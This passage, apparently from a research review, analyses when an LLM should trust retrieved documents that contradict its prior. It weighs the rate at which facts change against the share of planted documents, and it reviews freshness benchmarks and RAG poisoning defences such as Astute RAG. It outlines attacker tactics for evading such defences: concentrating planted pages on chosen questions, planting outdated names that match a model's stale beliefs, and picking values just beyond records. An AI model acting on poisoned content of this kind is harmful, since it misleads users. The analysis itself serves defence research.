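Lies and legitimate updates are about equally improbable under a model's prior, so that probability can't show whether to believe a document that contradicts the model. How often that kind of fact changes is more useful, and an operator can estimate it before reading the document. About one in nine large companies gets a new chief executive each year, so a page announcing one could easily be right, while a page that gives a new chemical symbol for gold is almost certainly wrong.

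### The chance that a contradicting document is true

Let c be the chance that a fact has changed since the model's cutoff, and s the share of retrieved documents that an attacker planted. Assume that the model was right at its cutoff, that honest documents are current, and that planted ones are always false and always contradict the model. An honest document then contradicts the model only if the fact has changed. So a share (1 − s)c of all documents contradict the model and are true, while a share s contradict it and are false. The chance that a contradicting document is true is

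(1 − s)c / ((1 − s)c + s)

| Chance that the fact has changed (c) | 1% of documents planted | 20% of documents planted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 91% | 29% |
| 90% | 99% | 78% |

In the middle row, with 1% planted, 100 of 10,000 documents are false and 990 report a real change. A check that rejected every contradiction would lose about ten true reports for each false one it stopped. A contradicting document is more likely to be true than false whenever c is larger than s/(1 − s), which is nearly s when s is small.

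If changes arrive at random at a steady rate, c grows with the time since the cutoff:

c = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

Zhang and Choi (2023) report in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* that, in a set of real Google queries whose answers depend on the date, 48% had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. That works out at 0.22 changes a year per question, so c for these questions is about 10% after six months and 20% after a year. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which defines the same quantity as "temporal staleness", puts it above 50% within months for fast-moving subjects. The two figures can both be right, because "time-dependent" covers facts that change at very different rates, such as share prices and the names of monarchs.

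For a model six months past its cutoff, with 1% of documents planted, the break-even rate is one change in about fifty years, and the document is the better source for anything that changes more often. With 20% planted, the break-even rate is one change every 21 months, and the model is the better source for most officeholders. Whether the check helps therefore depends heavily on the share of planted documents, s, which operators rarely know.

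An average value of s is also misleading, because attackers pick their questions. The texts planted in a PoisonedRAG attack affect only the question they target. Suppose an attacker targets one question in fifty and supplies half the documents retrieved for it. The average share is 1%, and with c at 10% the table gives a 91% chance that a contradicting document is true. But the chance is only 9% on the targeted questions and 100% on the rest. If an operator relaxes the check for facts that change often, those facts also become the best targets for attackers.

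Outdated pages also lower the figure. Honest pages that still give the old value agree with the model, so only those that have been updated can correctly contradict it. Just after a change, few have been. If one in five has, the 91% in the table falls to 66% and the 29% to 7%.

The model's own mistakes, however, weaken the case for rejecting contradictions, since an honest page also contradicts a model that was wrong all along. If the model was wrong at its cutoff about 5% of such facts, the 9% in the top row rises to 83%. Unless planted documents are common, the case is therefore strong only for facts that hardly ever change and that the model almost certainly learned correctly.

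### News events

A model usually has no old value to replace for a post-cutoff event, so the main question is whether it declines to answer. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a large set of models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, telling them not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if necessary. They then located the dates at which each model's accuracy dropped. On questions about news after each model's last drop, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b declined only 32%, and Google's small Gemma 3 4B declined 13%.

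When the model declines to answer, true and false reports both pass the check, as with the Swedish vote. When it guesses, it is nearly always wrong. After its scores dropped, gpt-oss-120b's answers averaged 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 2, so a check based on them would reject true reports almost as often as false ones. Either way, the attacker can choose any answer that fits the question.

Some news, such as a death, contradicts a belief because it ends a state of affairs that the model learned, so it counts as a changed fact for the check. Pęzik and colleagues mention a question about the date of George Foreman's death, 21 March 2025, which a model might answer by saying that he is still alive.

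### Officeholders and chief executives

Three reports put annual turnover among chief executives at 11% to 12%. Korn Ferry's *2025 Global CEO Succession in Large- and Mid-Cap Companies* counts 411 changes in 2025 among more than 3,600 companies, or 11%. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) counts 168 new chief executives among 1,500 US companies, also 11%. Russell Reynolds' *Global CEO Turnover Index* records 30 transitions in the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of 12%. At 12% a year, c reaches 10% after about ten and a half months. A model with a January 2026 cutoff reaches roughly that point in December 2026, so the middle row of the table applies to it.

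The assumption of a steady rate fits fairly well here. It predicts that about 45% of departing chief executives would have served less than five years, and Spencer Stuart reports nearly 40%. But the rate can change quickly. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) reports that the succession rate in the S&P 500, excluding the worst-performing quarter of companies, rose from 7% in 2024 to 12% in 2025. The rate among the worst performers was 14%, so poor performance was only a weak predictor of succession.

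The formula works less well for politicians with fixed terms. For a US president, c stays close to zero for most of the term and jumps on a date known years ahead. A check that used an average rate would be too lenient for most of the term and much too strict just after that date.

Models answer confidently about who holds these positions, even when the answer is out of date. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six open models 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. They tested whether existing methods could identify the facts that had changed since each model's cutoff. These methods, which look for uncertainty or falsehood, did little better than chance, with AUCs from 0.49 to 0.57.

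A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity did much better, at 0.83 to 0.95. It presumably picks up signs that a job was likely to change hands, since the model never read the news itself. Elbadry and colleagues also tested identical questions on pairs of models in which only the earlier model's training had ended before the change. The classifier nearly always gave the earlier model the higher score. A defence could use this signal to relax the check, but only if the operator can read the model's internal activity, which most commercial providers don't allow.

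Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, found that models answering from memory tended to do better on facts that had changed more often. They suggest that frequently updated pages appear more often in training data. Models' beliefs about jobs that change hands often may therefore not be weaker. The questions named a year, however, so the result doesn't show that the models knew which value was current.

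For changes that happened before the cutoff, *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* tested four open models on 8,746 handovers. The models did worst on heads of state, preferring the old leader in 7% to 24% of cases, depending on the model, even though they could produce the newer name. Starting the question with a date brought out the newer name in 61% to 81% of such conflicts across all the jobs tested. Adding the date is an easy improvement for defences whose prompts omit it, but it helps only with changes the model has already learned.

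A false report of a new chief executive contradicts the model just as a true one does, and it is plausible because about sixty S&P 500 companies change chief executive each year. After a real change, an attacker can also plant a document that gives the old name. This document matches the model's outdated answer, which breaks the assumption that planted documents contradict the model, so the check would favour the false document over a true one.

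### Prices

An exact price is almost certain to have changed since the cutoff. As c approaches 100%, the formula approaches 1 − s, the share of honest documents. A contradiction then gives no reason to distrust the page, because every current page would contradict the model.

How quickly this happens depends on how much movement counts as a change. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 2,226 dated US figures, including share prices, inflation, exchange rates and Federal Reserve decisions. Each numerical question offered four values, about one typical monthly change apart. For 47% of these figures, the previous month's value was still closest to the right option, and for the rest it was closer to a wrong one.

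Official interest rates change more slowly. The Federal Reserve left its target unchanged in 78% of the months tested. If each month were independent of the others, c would be 77% after half a year and 95% after a year. In practice, changes come in runs with long pauses between them, so c can stay low for a year and then rise within weeks.

Models are much less assertive about prices than about people. GPT-5 picked the right share price 59% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, but it claimed to know the answer only 5% of the time. Across the whole test, it correctly answered 61% of the questions it had said it didn't know. A defence whose first prompt allows "I don't know" will therefore probably get that answer for a price, and the true figure will pass the check. SeCon-RAG, which lacks that option, might do worse, because a price poorly recalled from training could count against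 the current one. These predictions are inferences, because Qian and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about past months. Their test also has no shop prices or air fares, which are probably the prices most users ask about.

The prior can still rule out absurd values. Intel's shares closed at $55.51 in January 2021, so a model that has learned this price could reasonably flag a page that lists them at $5,500, but it would have no basis for flagging $48. This gives buyers and investors little protection, because an attacker rarely needs an absurd number to mislead them.

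### Records

Records change less often, and usually in one direction. The height of the tallest building goes up, and the fastest time for a race goes down. A page that gives a lower height than the model's own answer is almost certainly wrong, unless someone has demolished the former tallest building, but a page that gives a greater height might be right. A check that tests only whether two values match ignores this difference. A test of direction would be easy to add, but an attacker could pass it by choosing a value slightly beyond the old record.

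Records seem to suit the check best, but less well than one might expect. A record that falls once every ten years on average has a c of about 5% after six months. If 1% of documents are planted, a page announcing a new record is then true 83% of the time. That figure would drop to the 9% in the table only if the record fell about once in five hundred years, a rate that fits chemical symbols better than sport or architecture.

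The check does help on a question that attackers have targeted. If half the pages are planted, the same announcement is true only 5% of the time, so an operator who rejects it will seldom lose a real record. But the rate at which records change can also drift. Zhang and Choi give the world's tallest building as an example of a fact that changes more often as technology advances, so a rate taken from past records would be too low.

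### Predicting how long a fact will last

Sorting facts into four kinds is crude, and a system could instead estimate the rate for each question. Zhang and Choi introduced this task as fact-duration prediction. They trained small language models on the dates of successive answers in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and on news phrases such as "a new 12 month contract". On time-dependent facts from Google queries, the models predicted 65% of durations to within three years, compared with 11% for always guessing the average. Some errors were very large, and the average error was about eight years.

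They then multiplied a question-answering system's confidence by 1 − c, the predicted chance that the fact had not changed since training. This improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. For a system answering from memory, the calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.13, close to the 0.12 they got by specifying exactly which answers had changed. For a system that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, it fell from 0.43 to 0.24.

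A defence could discount the model's prior in the same way and check claims about chemical symbols more strictly than claims about chief executives. Zhang and Choi didn't test this against planted documents. Their method counts the duration from the training date, not from when the answer became true, so it treats a leader in the last year of a four-year term like one who has just taken office.

Newer models can estimate these rates only roughly. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) had six models sort 4,031 questions into twelve classes, ranging from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change. The best accuracy was 52%, or 79% if a neighbouring class also counts as correct. Another language model wrote the reference labels, which matched the majority view of human annotators 76% of the time, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes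 in the labels.

For about a quarter of the questions, how fast the answer changes depends on the situation. The leader of the Olympic medal table changes by the hour during the Games and not at all between them. When Piryani and colleagues gave their best model two situations with different rates of change, it got both rates right in only 15% of cases. They class the chief executive of Twitter as a slow and steady fact, although the company changed chief executives three times between late 2021 and mid-2023.

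Edit histories don't directly measure how often facts change. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) finds that a Wikipedia article's opening sentence lasts a median of 46 days, while the fields in its summary box last 3,740 days. Most new opening sentences presumably reword the same facts, so an operator who set c from edits to the text would greatly overestimate how often the facts change.

### How old is the model's knowledge?

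The formula also needs the number of years since the cutoff, which is uncertain even when the provider publishes a cutoff date. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's effective cutoff often differs drastically from the reported one and varies between the sources in its training data.

Meta, for example, gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.3 70B. On news questions, Pęzik and colleagues measured drops in February and September 2023. On financial figures, Qian and colleagues found that accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, though the model's self-reported knowledge extended to early 2023. By December 2026, c would be 30% if the model's knowledge of chief executives ended in December 2023, and 48% if it ended in mid-2021. GPT-5 did much better, since its measured and self-reported knowledge both ended in the same quarter as its stated cutoff of September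 2024.

Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't solve this. Claude Sonnet 4's answer was April 2024, while Anthropic states January 2025 and the measured drops came in February 2023 and December 2024. For gpt-oss-120b, the model's answer was September 2021, the measured date was September 2023 and OpenAI's was July 2024. Both answers were earlier than the last measured drop, so using them would overstate c and make the check too lenient. Provider dates are often too late, which makes the check too strict, but they can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge can run up to a few months past the stated date. If the provider doesn't update a model after release, the release date is a firm upper limit on its cutoff.

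A defence can state today's date in its prompt, but the model may not apply that date to its own knowledge. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested models with phrases such as "In 2021 there" and recorded the year at which the next verb switched from past to present or future. In 13 base models, which had no training as assistants, the switch was on average about ten months from the cutoff. In another test, the prompt stated a different current year. The model repeated that year when asked in 94.6% of cases, but its verbs switched at that year in only 1.7%. Verb tense is a narrow test, and a model could still reason correctly about an old belief. But a model that can repeat the date hasn't necessarily worked out that its information about chief executives is a year old.

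## How do FreshQA, RealTimeQA and their successors measure up-to-date answers?

FreshQA and RealTimeQA test whether a system's answers are current. FreshQA keeps the same questions and updates the answers when the world changes, so many of its questions are about changed facts. RealTimeQA asked new questions about each week's news, mostly about post-cutoff events. The systems in both studies had no prior-consistency check, so the scores measure clean accuracy without a defence. They show how readily models adopt new information from documents, which a check could reduce.

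### FreshQA

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, had researchers and freelancers write 600 questions, and tested models on 500 of them, 125 from each of four classes:

- Never-changing questions have answers that almost never change, such as which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
- Slow-changing questions have answers that change over several years, such as how many models Tesla sells.
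- Fast-changing questions have answers that change within a year or less, such as the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres, a board game prize.
- False-premise questions assume something untrue. One asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he wasn't allowed to play.

The maintainers update the answers by hand. To keep this manageable, they left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week and gave each remaining question a date for its next review. Some answers can still go stale between updates, and the benchmark then marks a correct new answer wrong.

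Vu and colleagues graded every response in two ways. Relaxed grading gives credit if the main answer is right, even if some other details are false or outdated. Strict grading requires every claim to be true and current. Under strict grading, a response with a warning that its information may be outdated gets credit only if the fact has clearly not changed.

In April 2023, GPT-4 without search scored 28.6% under strict grading and 46.4% under relaxed grading. Adding search results to the prompt raised these scores to 75.6% and 77.8%. The method, FreshPrompt, sends the question to Google word for word and lists each result with its source, date, title and a snippet. It sorts the results from oldest to newest and keeps the ten most recent for GPT-4. The prompt also includes five worked examples that show the reasoning behind the most current answer.

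The table gives strict accuracy by class. The last column shows accuracy when the prompt includes an extra line telling the model to check whether the question's premise is valid before answering.

| Class | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with search results | GPT-3.5 with search results | GPT-3.5 with search results and premise check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 64.3% | 94.4% | 80.2% | 38.9% |
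| Slow-changing | 4.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% | 28.0% |
| Fast-changing | 12.0% | 59.2% | 46.4% | 14.4% |
| False-premise | 33.9% | 71.0% | 36.3% | 59.7% |

GPT-4 gained most on slow-changing questions, where a model is quite likely to have learned an old value. This suggests that it usually replaced its old answer when the prompt contained a newer one. But refusals also lowered the scores without search, because they count as wrong just as stale answers do, and only a stale answer can conflict with a document. GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions and ChatGPT refused 16%.

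The premise check, the closest thing in this study to a defence, helped GPT-3.5 reject false premises but cut its accuracy by more than two thirds on fast-changing questions and by half on never-changing ones. The instruction therefore seems to have made the model more likely to reject questions in general. With the same instruction, GPT-4 gained 6.4 points on false premises and lost only 2.4 on fast-changing questions. The instruction tells the model to check the question, not the documents, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much a prior-consistency check would reduce accuracy. They do suggest that the loss from a cautious prompt depends heavily on the model.

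GPT-4's score rose from 61.4% with one search result to 77.6% with fifteen. The order of the results mattered less than their number. In a version with only the snippets, GPT-4 scored 74.8% with the newest results last and 72.4% with them in random order.

### RealTimeQA

In *REALTIME QA*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) posted about 30 multiple-choice questions every Saturday, taken from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, The Week and USA Today. Anyone could submit a system's answers until the next set appeared. The first year of real-time results, to June 2023, covers 1,470 questions. About one in ten didn't need recent information. For example, in the week that Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, one quiz asked when the browser first appeared. The researchers answered 96.7% of a sample correctly using Google.

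RealTimeQA ran six baseline systems each week. The best one gave GPT-3 five articles from a search of three news sites and answered 66.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. GPT-3 scored 44.9% without documents and 43.9% with passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the old passages didn't help. When GPT-3 had to write its own answers, it scored 34.6% with the news articles, 15.3% without documents and 13.3% with the Wikipedia passages.

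Most of the failures came from the search. Kasai and colleagues classified the best system's written answers from the first six weeks by hand. The model was right on 52%, the search failed on 34%, and the model misread the articles on 13%. In July 2022, for example, one question asked which head of state had announced his resignation that week, and the expected answer was Boris Johnson. The search returned only articles from 2021 and earlier, two of them about the resignation of Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York. GPT-3 answered "Andrew Cuomo". Without documents, it named Shinzo Abe, the former Japanese prime minister.

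Both answers are outdated, but "Cuomo" came from the documents and "Abe" from the model's prior. An outdated answer from a RAG system is therefore weak evidence that the model rejected a newer document, since the search may not have found one. In that case, removing a prior-consistency check would not help.

Kasai and colleagues also tested the effect of adding dates to both the question and the articles. GPT-3 chose the right option 69.3% of the time with the dates and 65.9% without any. When it wrote its own answers, 28.7% matched the correct answer exactly, with or without dates.

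### How the questions age

A question about the news stops testing a model's post-cutoff knowledge once the model has been trained on that news. In *NEOQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured this by giving GPT-4 Turbo 2,208 RealTimeQA questions without any documents. The benchmark data they used end on 12 January 2024, so they collected 660 later questions from archived quizzes. The model did better on older questions, and its accuracy dropped sharply around March 2023, several months before its reported cutoff of December 2023. Accuracy stayed above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because common sense rules out some of the options. Glockner and colleagues note that the later questions may also have been harder, though they found the same downward trend across models.

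A model with a June 2026 cutoff has trained on almost two and a half years of text written after the last quiz in RealTimeQA's published set. A true article about Johnson's resignation agrees with that model's prior, so a prior-consistency check would accept it while still rejecting many planted lies. Papers on poisoning defences do use RealTimeQA, but testing such a check on it with a current model will understate how often the check would reject true articles about this week's news.

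Models can answer some of even the newest questions from memory. Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024), in *RetrievalQA*, took 397 RealTimeQA questions from October 2023 to January 2024 and 127 fast-changing questions from FreshQA. They asked GPT-4 to answer them without documents and discarded every question where its answer shared a word with the correct one, which left only 188 of the RealTimeQA questions and 54 of the FreshQA questions. This filter probably overstates how much GPT-4 knew, because one shared word can be a coincidence. Similarly, when they scored other models, an answer that placed the NeurIPS conference in Montreal, Canada counted as correct because the true location was Vancouver, Canada.

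FreshQA ages even when its answers are updated, because newer models learn the newer answers too. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% on FreshQA without search, about what GPT-4 achieved with search results in 2023. The grading may have differed, and half of the original test questions had answers that never change or had false premises, so they required little recent knowledge. On LiveNewsBench's own questions, which are based on recent news, the same model scored 20.5%.

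Researchers still use FreshQA to test recent knowledge. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) tested five models on 500 FreshQA questions and found that each did best with its provider's built-in search. This compares search services fairly, but a high score no longer shows that the search supplied the answer.

### Newer designs

To keep their questions from going out of date, Glockner and colleagues used GPT-4o to write news articles about fictional events, people and companies. Models can't have learned these facts in training, although GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 53.6% of a sample of the two-step, four-option questions without seeing any articles. The design suits tests of reading comprehension, but it can't show what a prior-consistency check does to a changed fact, because no model learned an old value for an invented company.

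*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes new questions from the news each time someone runs it. It collects articles from the past 24 hours, has GPT-4.1 write multiple-choice questions about them, and uses a second prompt to discard unclear ones. A run yields around 2,000 questions, and the one for 22 March 2025 produced 2,350 and cost $4.21. Human reviewers judged 92% of a sample to be clear, and all the answers they checked matched the source articles.

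Li and colleagues tested models without documents, with the article behind each question, and with articles found by a search. Without documents, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 54.0%, well above guessing, partly because many stories had been running for months. With the article behind the question, most models above about 4 billion parameters scored 90% to 95%. When the articles came from a search, the result depended on the search method. Llama 3.1 8B scored 93.5% with three articles from a simple keyword search of one day's news, and 77.7% with three from an embedding-based search.

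Giving the models the right article removes retrieval failure from the score, which then measures true-passage accuracy. These models miss only 5% to 10% of the questions through disbelief and misreading combined. This is encouraging, but the models had no defence, most of the questions were about new events, and the true answer was always among the options. Adding a check could reduce that accuracy, and OKBench could be used to measure the reduction with little effort.

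RT-QA covers facts that change too quickly for people to update the answers by hand. It pairs each of its 320 Chinese questions with a short program that visits a website and computes the answer when the test runs (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*). One question asks for Beijing's average temperature over the previous three days. Harder versions describe the city indirectly, for example as the host of a particular summit. Websites change their layout, and about 5% of the programs needed repair during the evaluation.

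Eight models with search and browsing tools were tested on six days in January 2026. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 scored highest at 46.5%, while Claude 4.5 scored 43.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 41.0%. Scores varied from day to day. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, rose from 30.1% to 41.6% overnight.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues analysed more than 7,000 failed attempts and attributed 45% to retrieval, including 20% where the model relied on search snippets without opening the page. Another 20% involved confusion about dates. In one case, the model had to identify a city from an event in October 2025 and then find which exhibitions were opening there "this month". It searched for exhibitions in October 2025, although the test took place in January 2026. The analysis has no category for cases where the model found the right page but rejected its content, so any such cases are counted under other categories.

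Changing the prompt raised Qwen3 235B's score from 16.0% to 30.6%. The new prompt stressed real-time information, told the model to work out relative dates, and warned it not to confuse dates in documents with the current date. A separate test of a stronger warning is less convincing, because accuracy on the middle level of difficulty was 40.4% with the warning but had already reached 40.2% without it five days earlier. The first result still suggests that instructions about time are worth adding to a defence's prompts.

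*LiveSearch* (2026) applies the same idea to finance. The wording of each question stays fixed while code refreshes the answer from professional data. The web pages a model finds may mix current and old values, or figures for different reporting periods. The task is close to the problem of changed facts, because a system must find the current figure rather than repeat one that used to be correct.

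### What the scores can't reveal about a check

An overall score combines how often the search finds the right page with how often the model accepts it. If the search finds the new page for 80% of the questions and the model accepts it 90% of the time, the system gives the right answer from that page on 72% of the questions. A search that succeeds 90% of the time, with a model that accepts 80% of the pages, gives the same result, but the model rejects the right page on 18% of the questions instead of 8%. Supplying the passage directly, as OKBench does in one condition and FutureBench does throughout, removes the effect of search from the score.

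Many news benchmarks favour post-cutoff events over changed facts, and *LiveNewsBench* tells its question generator to avoid facts that are likely to change. FreshQA includes changed facts, but averaging over its four question classes hides much of a prior-consistency check's effect on accuracy. If a check lowered accuracy on fast-changing questions by 20 points and did not affect the other classes, the overall score would fall by only five.

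*SealQA* (2025) contains questions that produce conflicting or misleading search results, and a quarter of them have fast-changing answers. This is closer to what a defence would face. But the questions were revised repeatedly until several models failed on them, so the error rates don't measure how often a system fails in normal use.

None of the benchmarks above includes planted documents, but *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) adds outdated or adversarial documents to questions from FreshQA, SealQA and a third set. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 64.6% with outdated documents and to 34.0% in one adversarial setting, so a defence against adversarial documents could help a lot. The study's shared answer-generation prompt instructs the model to use only the documents and to find the latest value by their dates. This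 discourages the model from using its prior, so the results don't show what a check based on the prior would do.

### What a direct test would need

A test of the cost would have to compare the same system with and without the check, on facts chosen for the particular model. The PayPal example can illustrate the steps:

1. **Choose the facts.** The model must have learned that Alex Chriss ran PayPal, and its training data must end before news of Enrique Lores's appointment. This has to be settled separately for each model. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the end of Myanmar's state of emergency in July 2025 was new to six of their seven models. The test also needs unchanged facts and post-cutoff events for comparison.
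2. **Record the prior.** Before it sees any documents, the model answers several times. The test stores whether it names Chriss, names Lores, names someone else or declines. Zhang and colleagues' filter recorded only whether GPT-4's answer overlapped with the correct one, so it treated stale answers and refusals alike.
3. **Supply the documents.** In one run the model gets a true page about Lores, and in another it gets a planted page that gives an equally plausible false name. Further runs add old articles about Chriss, since a real search would probably return some.
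4. **Report the results separately.** True-passage accuracy, stale answers and attack success rate should each appear with and without the check, and for each kind of prior. Otherwise a gain on unchanged facts could hide a loss on changed ones.

The test also needs enough questions. With 125 questions, the size of each original FreshQA class, the 95% margin of error on a score near 50% is about nine points either way. With 30 questions, the size of a weekly RealTimeQA set, it is about eighteen. Using the same questions with and without the check narrows the margin, but detecting that the check lowers the score by a few points would still take a few hundred questions about changed facts.

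Questions are easy to generate automatically but harder to check. Pęzik and colleagues started with 8,400 generated questions about the news and kept about a fifth after checking them by hand, rejecting some because they concerned scheduled events or outcomes that the press had already reported. Changes of chief executive are easier to verify, and the 411 that Korn Ferry counted in 2025 might be enough for a yearly test. But the model would have to know the previous chief executive's name in each case, which probably rules out many of the smaller companies.

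## What do the defences cost on questions about the news?

No published study seems to have run such a test, but Shen and colleagues come fairly close. They tested Astute RAG and three other defences, with no planted documents, on weekly news questions from RealTimeQA and older general questions from Natural Questions. With GPT-4o mini, Astute RAG lowered accuracy by 17 points on the news questions and by about 8 on the older ones. With Mistral 7B, it lowered accuracy by 21 points on the news questions and made no difference on the older ones. With Llama 3.2 3B, it raised accuracy slightly on both.

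### Clean accuracy on news and on older questions

Each system received ten retrieved passages per question, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Defence | Mistral 7B, news | Mistral 7B, older | Llama 3.2 3B, news | Llama 3.2 3B, older | GPT-4o mini, news | GPT-4o mini, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 56.2 | 64 | 58.4 | 77 | 66.6 |
| Astute RAG | 43 | 56.2 | 66 | 62.2 | 60 | 59.0 |
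| InstructRAG | 70 | 64.0 | 66 | 60.2 | 68 | 54.8 |
| RobustRAG | 56 | 46.4 | 65 | 51.4 | 71 | 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 60.0 | 70 | 60.2 | 76 | 66.0 |

The last three defences never have the model write down its own belief. InstructRAG has the model explain how the passages support its answer. RobustRAG, from Xiang, Wu and colleagues' *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), has the model answer from separate groups of passages, then keeps the keywords that recur. Xiang and colleagues assume that the prior is unavailable or unreliable, since otherwise there would be no need to search. ReliabilityRAG, Shen and colleagues' own method, looks for the largest set of passages that don't contradict one another.

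These three serve as a rough control. RobustRAG lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons, but no model lost more on the news than on the older questions. InstructRAG lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 9 points on the news and 11.8 on the older questions, and ReliabilityRAG never lowered accuracy by more than a point. So defences in general don't seem to do more harm on news questions. Astute RAG is the only one of the four with a much larger loss on the news, and the only one that adds the model's memory to the evidence.

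The news set has only 100 questions, compared with 500 from Natural Questions. If we treat the scores with and without the defence as independent samples, the 95% interval for GPT-4o mini's 17-point loss on news runs from about 4 to 30 points. GPT-4o mini loses about 9 points more on news than on older questions, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Mistral loses 21 points more on news, with an interval from about 6 to 36, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

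### Does the prior cause the loss?

When Shen and colleagues replaced the first of the ten retrieved passages with a false one, Astute RAG made GPT-4o mini more accurate on TriviaQA, a set of older trivia questions, but less accurate on questions about the news. On TriviaQA, the attack reduced accuracy from 72.8% to 43.4% without a defence, but only from 70.2% to 66.4% with Astute RAG. On the news questions, it reduced accuracy from 77% to 45% without a defence and from 60% to 39% with Astute RAG.

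All three models showed this contrast. Under the attack, Astute RAG scored 8 to 23 points higher than no defence on TriviaQA, but 6 to 19 points lower on the news. This would be expected if the models' memory often held the right answer to a trivia question but rarely to a news question. Astute RAG therefore lowered accuracy on clean news without protecting news answers against this attack. The results were more mixed when the false passage came last. Mistral then scored 33% on the news with Astute RAG and 17% without it, GPT-4o mini scored about the same either way, and Llama did worse with the defence.

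Llama's results on clean news don't seem to fit this explanation. It is the smallest of the models and probably knows the least, so it should have lost the most accuracy if its memory were to blame. But it may have hardly used its memory. In another attack, where the first passage was an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, Llama's accuracy on the news fell to 3% with Astute RAG, compared with 48% without a defence. A model that accepts whatever is in the passages would rarely reject anything, including true news. However, following an instruction isn't quite the same as believing a claim, and the false passage without an instruction lowered Llama's accuracy only to 36%.

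With 50 passages, Mistral's accuracy on the news fell from 67% without a defence to 26% with Astute RAG. That loss of 41 points, up from 21 with 10 passages, is harder to explain, because the passage from memory is now one of at most 51 instead of one of 11 and should carry less weight. GPT-4o mini's loss stayed at 17 points.

The length of the prompt may contribute to the loss. Wang and colleagues warn that Astute RAG depends on models that follow instructions and reason well, and they left longer inputs to future work. But a long prompt should also hurt on older questions, where Mistral lost only 6.6 points. Perhaps a small model that can't sort 50 passages falls back on what it remembers, which is often good enough for Natural Questions but rarely for the news. In that case, the wrong answers come from the prior, but the model gives them because it can't handle the prompt.

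### Other explanations

The undefended system and Astute RAG differ in more than the use of memory. Shen and colleagues' standard prompt tells the model to use the passages "and not prior knowledge", to answer only in keywords, and to write "I don't know" if nothing is relevant. Astute RAG works in several steps, so the scores reflect the whole procedure.

Refusals may account for some of the loss. The grader could label an answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, but the published accuracy counts only the correct ones. If a model declined to answer because its memory conflicted with the passages, that would lower the score as much as a stale answer, even though a stale answer is usually worse for the user.

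The grader is probably not the cause of the gap. Shen and colleagues made a five-option multiple-choice version of the news questions that a program can mark, but they ran it only with Mistral and only with planted instructions. When the instruction came first, Mistral scored 30% with Astute RAG and 51% without a defence. The gap was about the same size in the free-answer version, where the scores were 31% and 49%.

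A shortage of evidence doesn't explain much of the loss on news questions either. On average, 26% of the passages retrieved for a news question contained the right answer word for word, compared with 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. With Astute RAG, GPT-4o mini lost only 2.6 points on TriviaQA, where the loss should have been largest if scarce evidence alone made the method fail.

A larger part of the loss may come from how well the method suits a particular model or setup. Shen and colleagues found that Astute RAG lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on Natural Questions by 7.6 points. But Wang and colleagues found that it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 44.4% to 52.2%, and Zhou and colleagues, who compared it with TrustRAG, found that it raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 81%. RobustRAG's results vary too. It scored 71% in one of Xiang and colleagues' own tests on RealTimeQA,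 two points above the undefended system, whereas Shen and colleagues measured losses of 6 and 8 points with two of their three models. GPT-4o mini lost 17 points on the news, and since it lost about 8 on Natural Questions, perhaps 8 of the 17 have little to do with news. That leaves about 9 points for the prior and everything else to explain.

### The "news" was mostly old

Shen and colleagues reused the 100 questions that Xiang and colleagues published, partly because current search results would be a poor match for the old questions. They note that the latest public RealTimeQA data appear to be from 2023. The benchmark started in June 2022, so nearly all the questions should date from 2022 or 2023.

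They don't compare these dates with the models' cutoffs. GPT-4o mini's cutoff is October 2023, and Meta gives December 2023 for Llama 3.2. Mistral publishes no cutoff for its model but released this version in December 2023. Most of the questions are therefore probably about events from before the cutoffs, at least for GPT-4o mini and Llama, so the result can't be mainly about events the models had no chance to learn.

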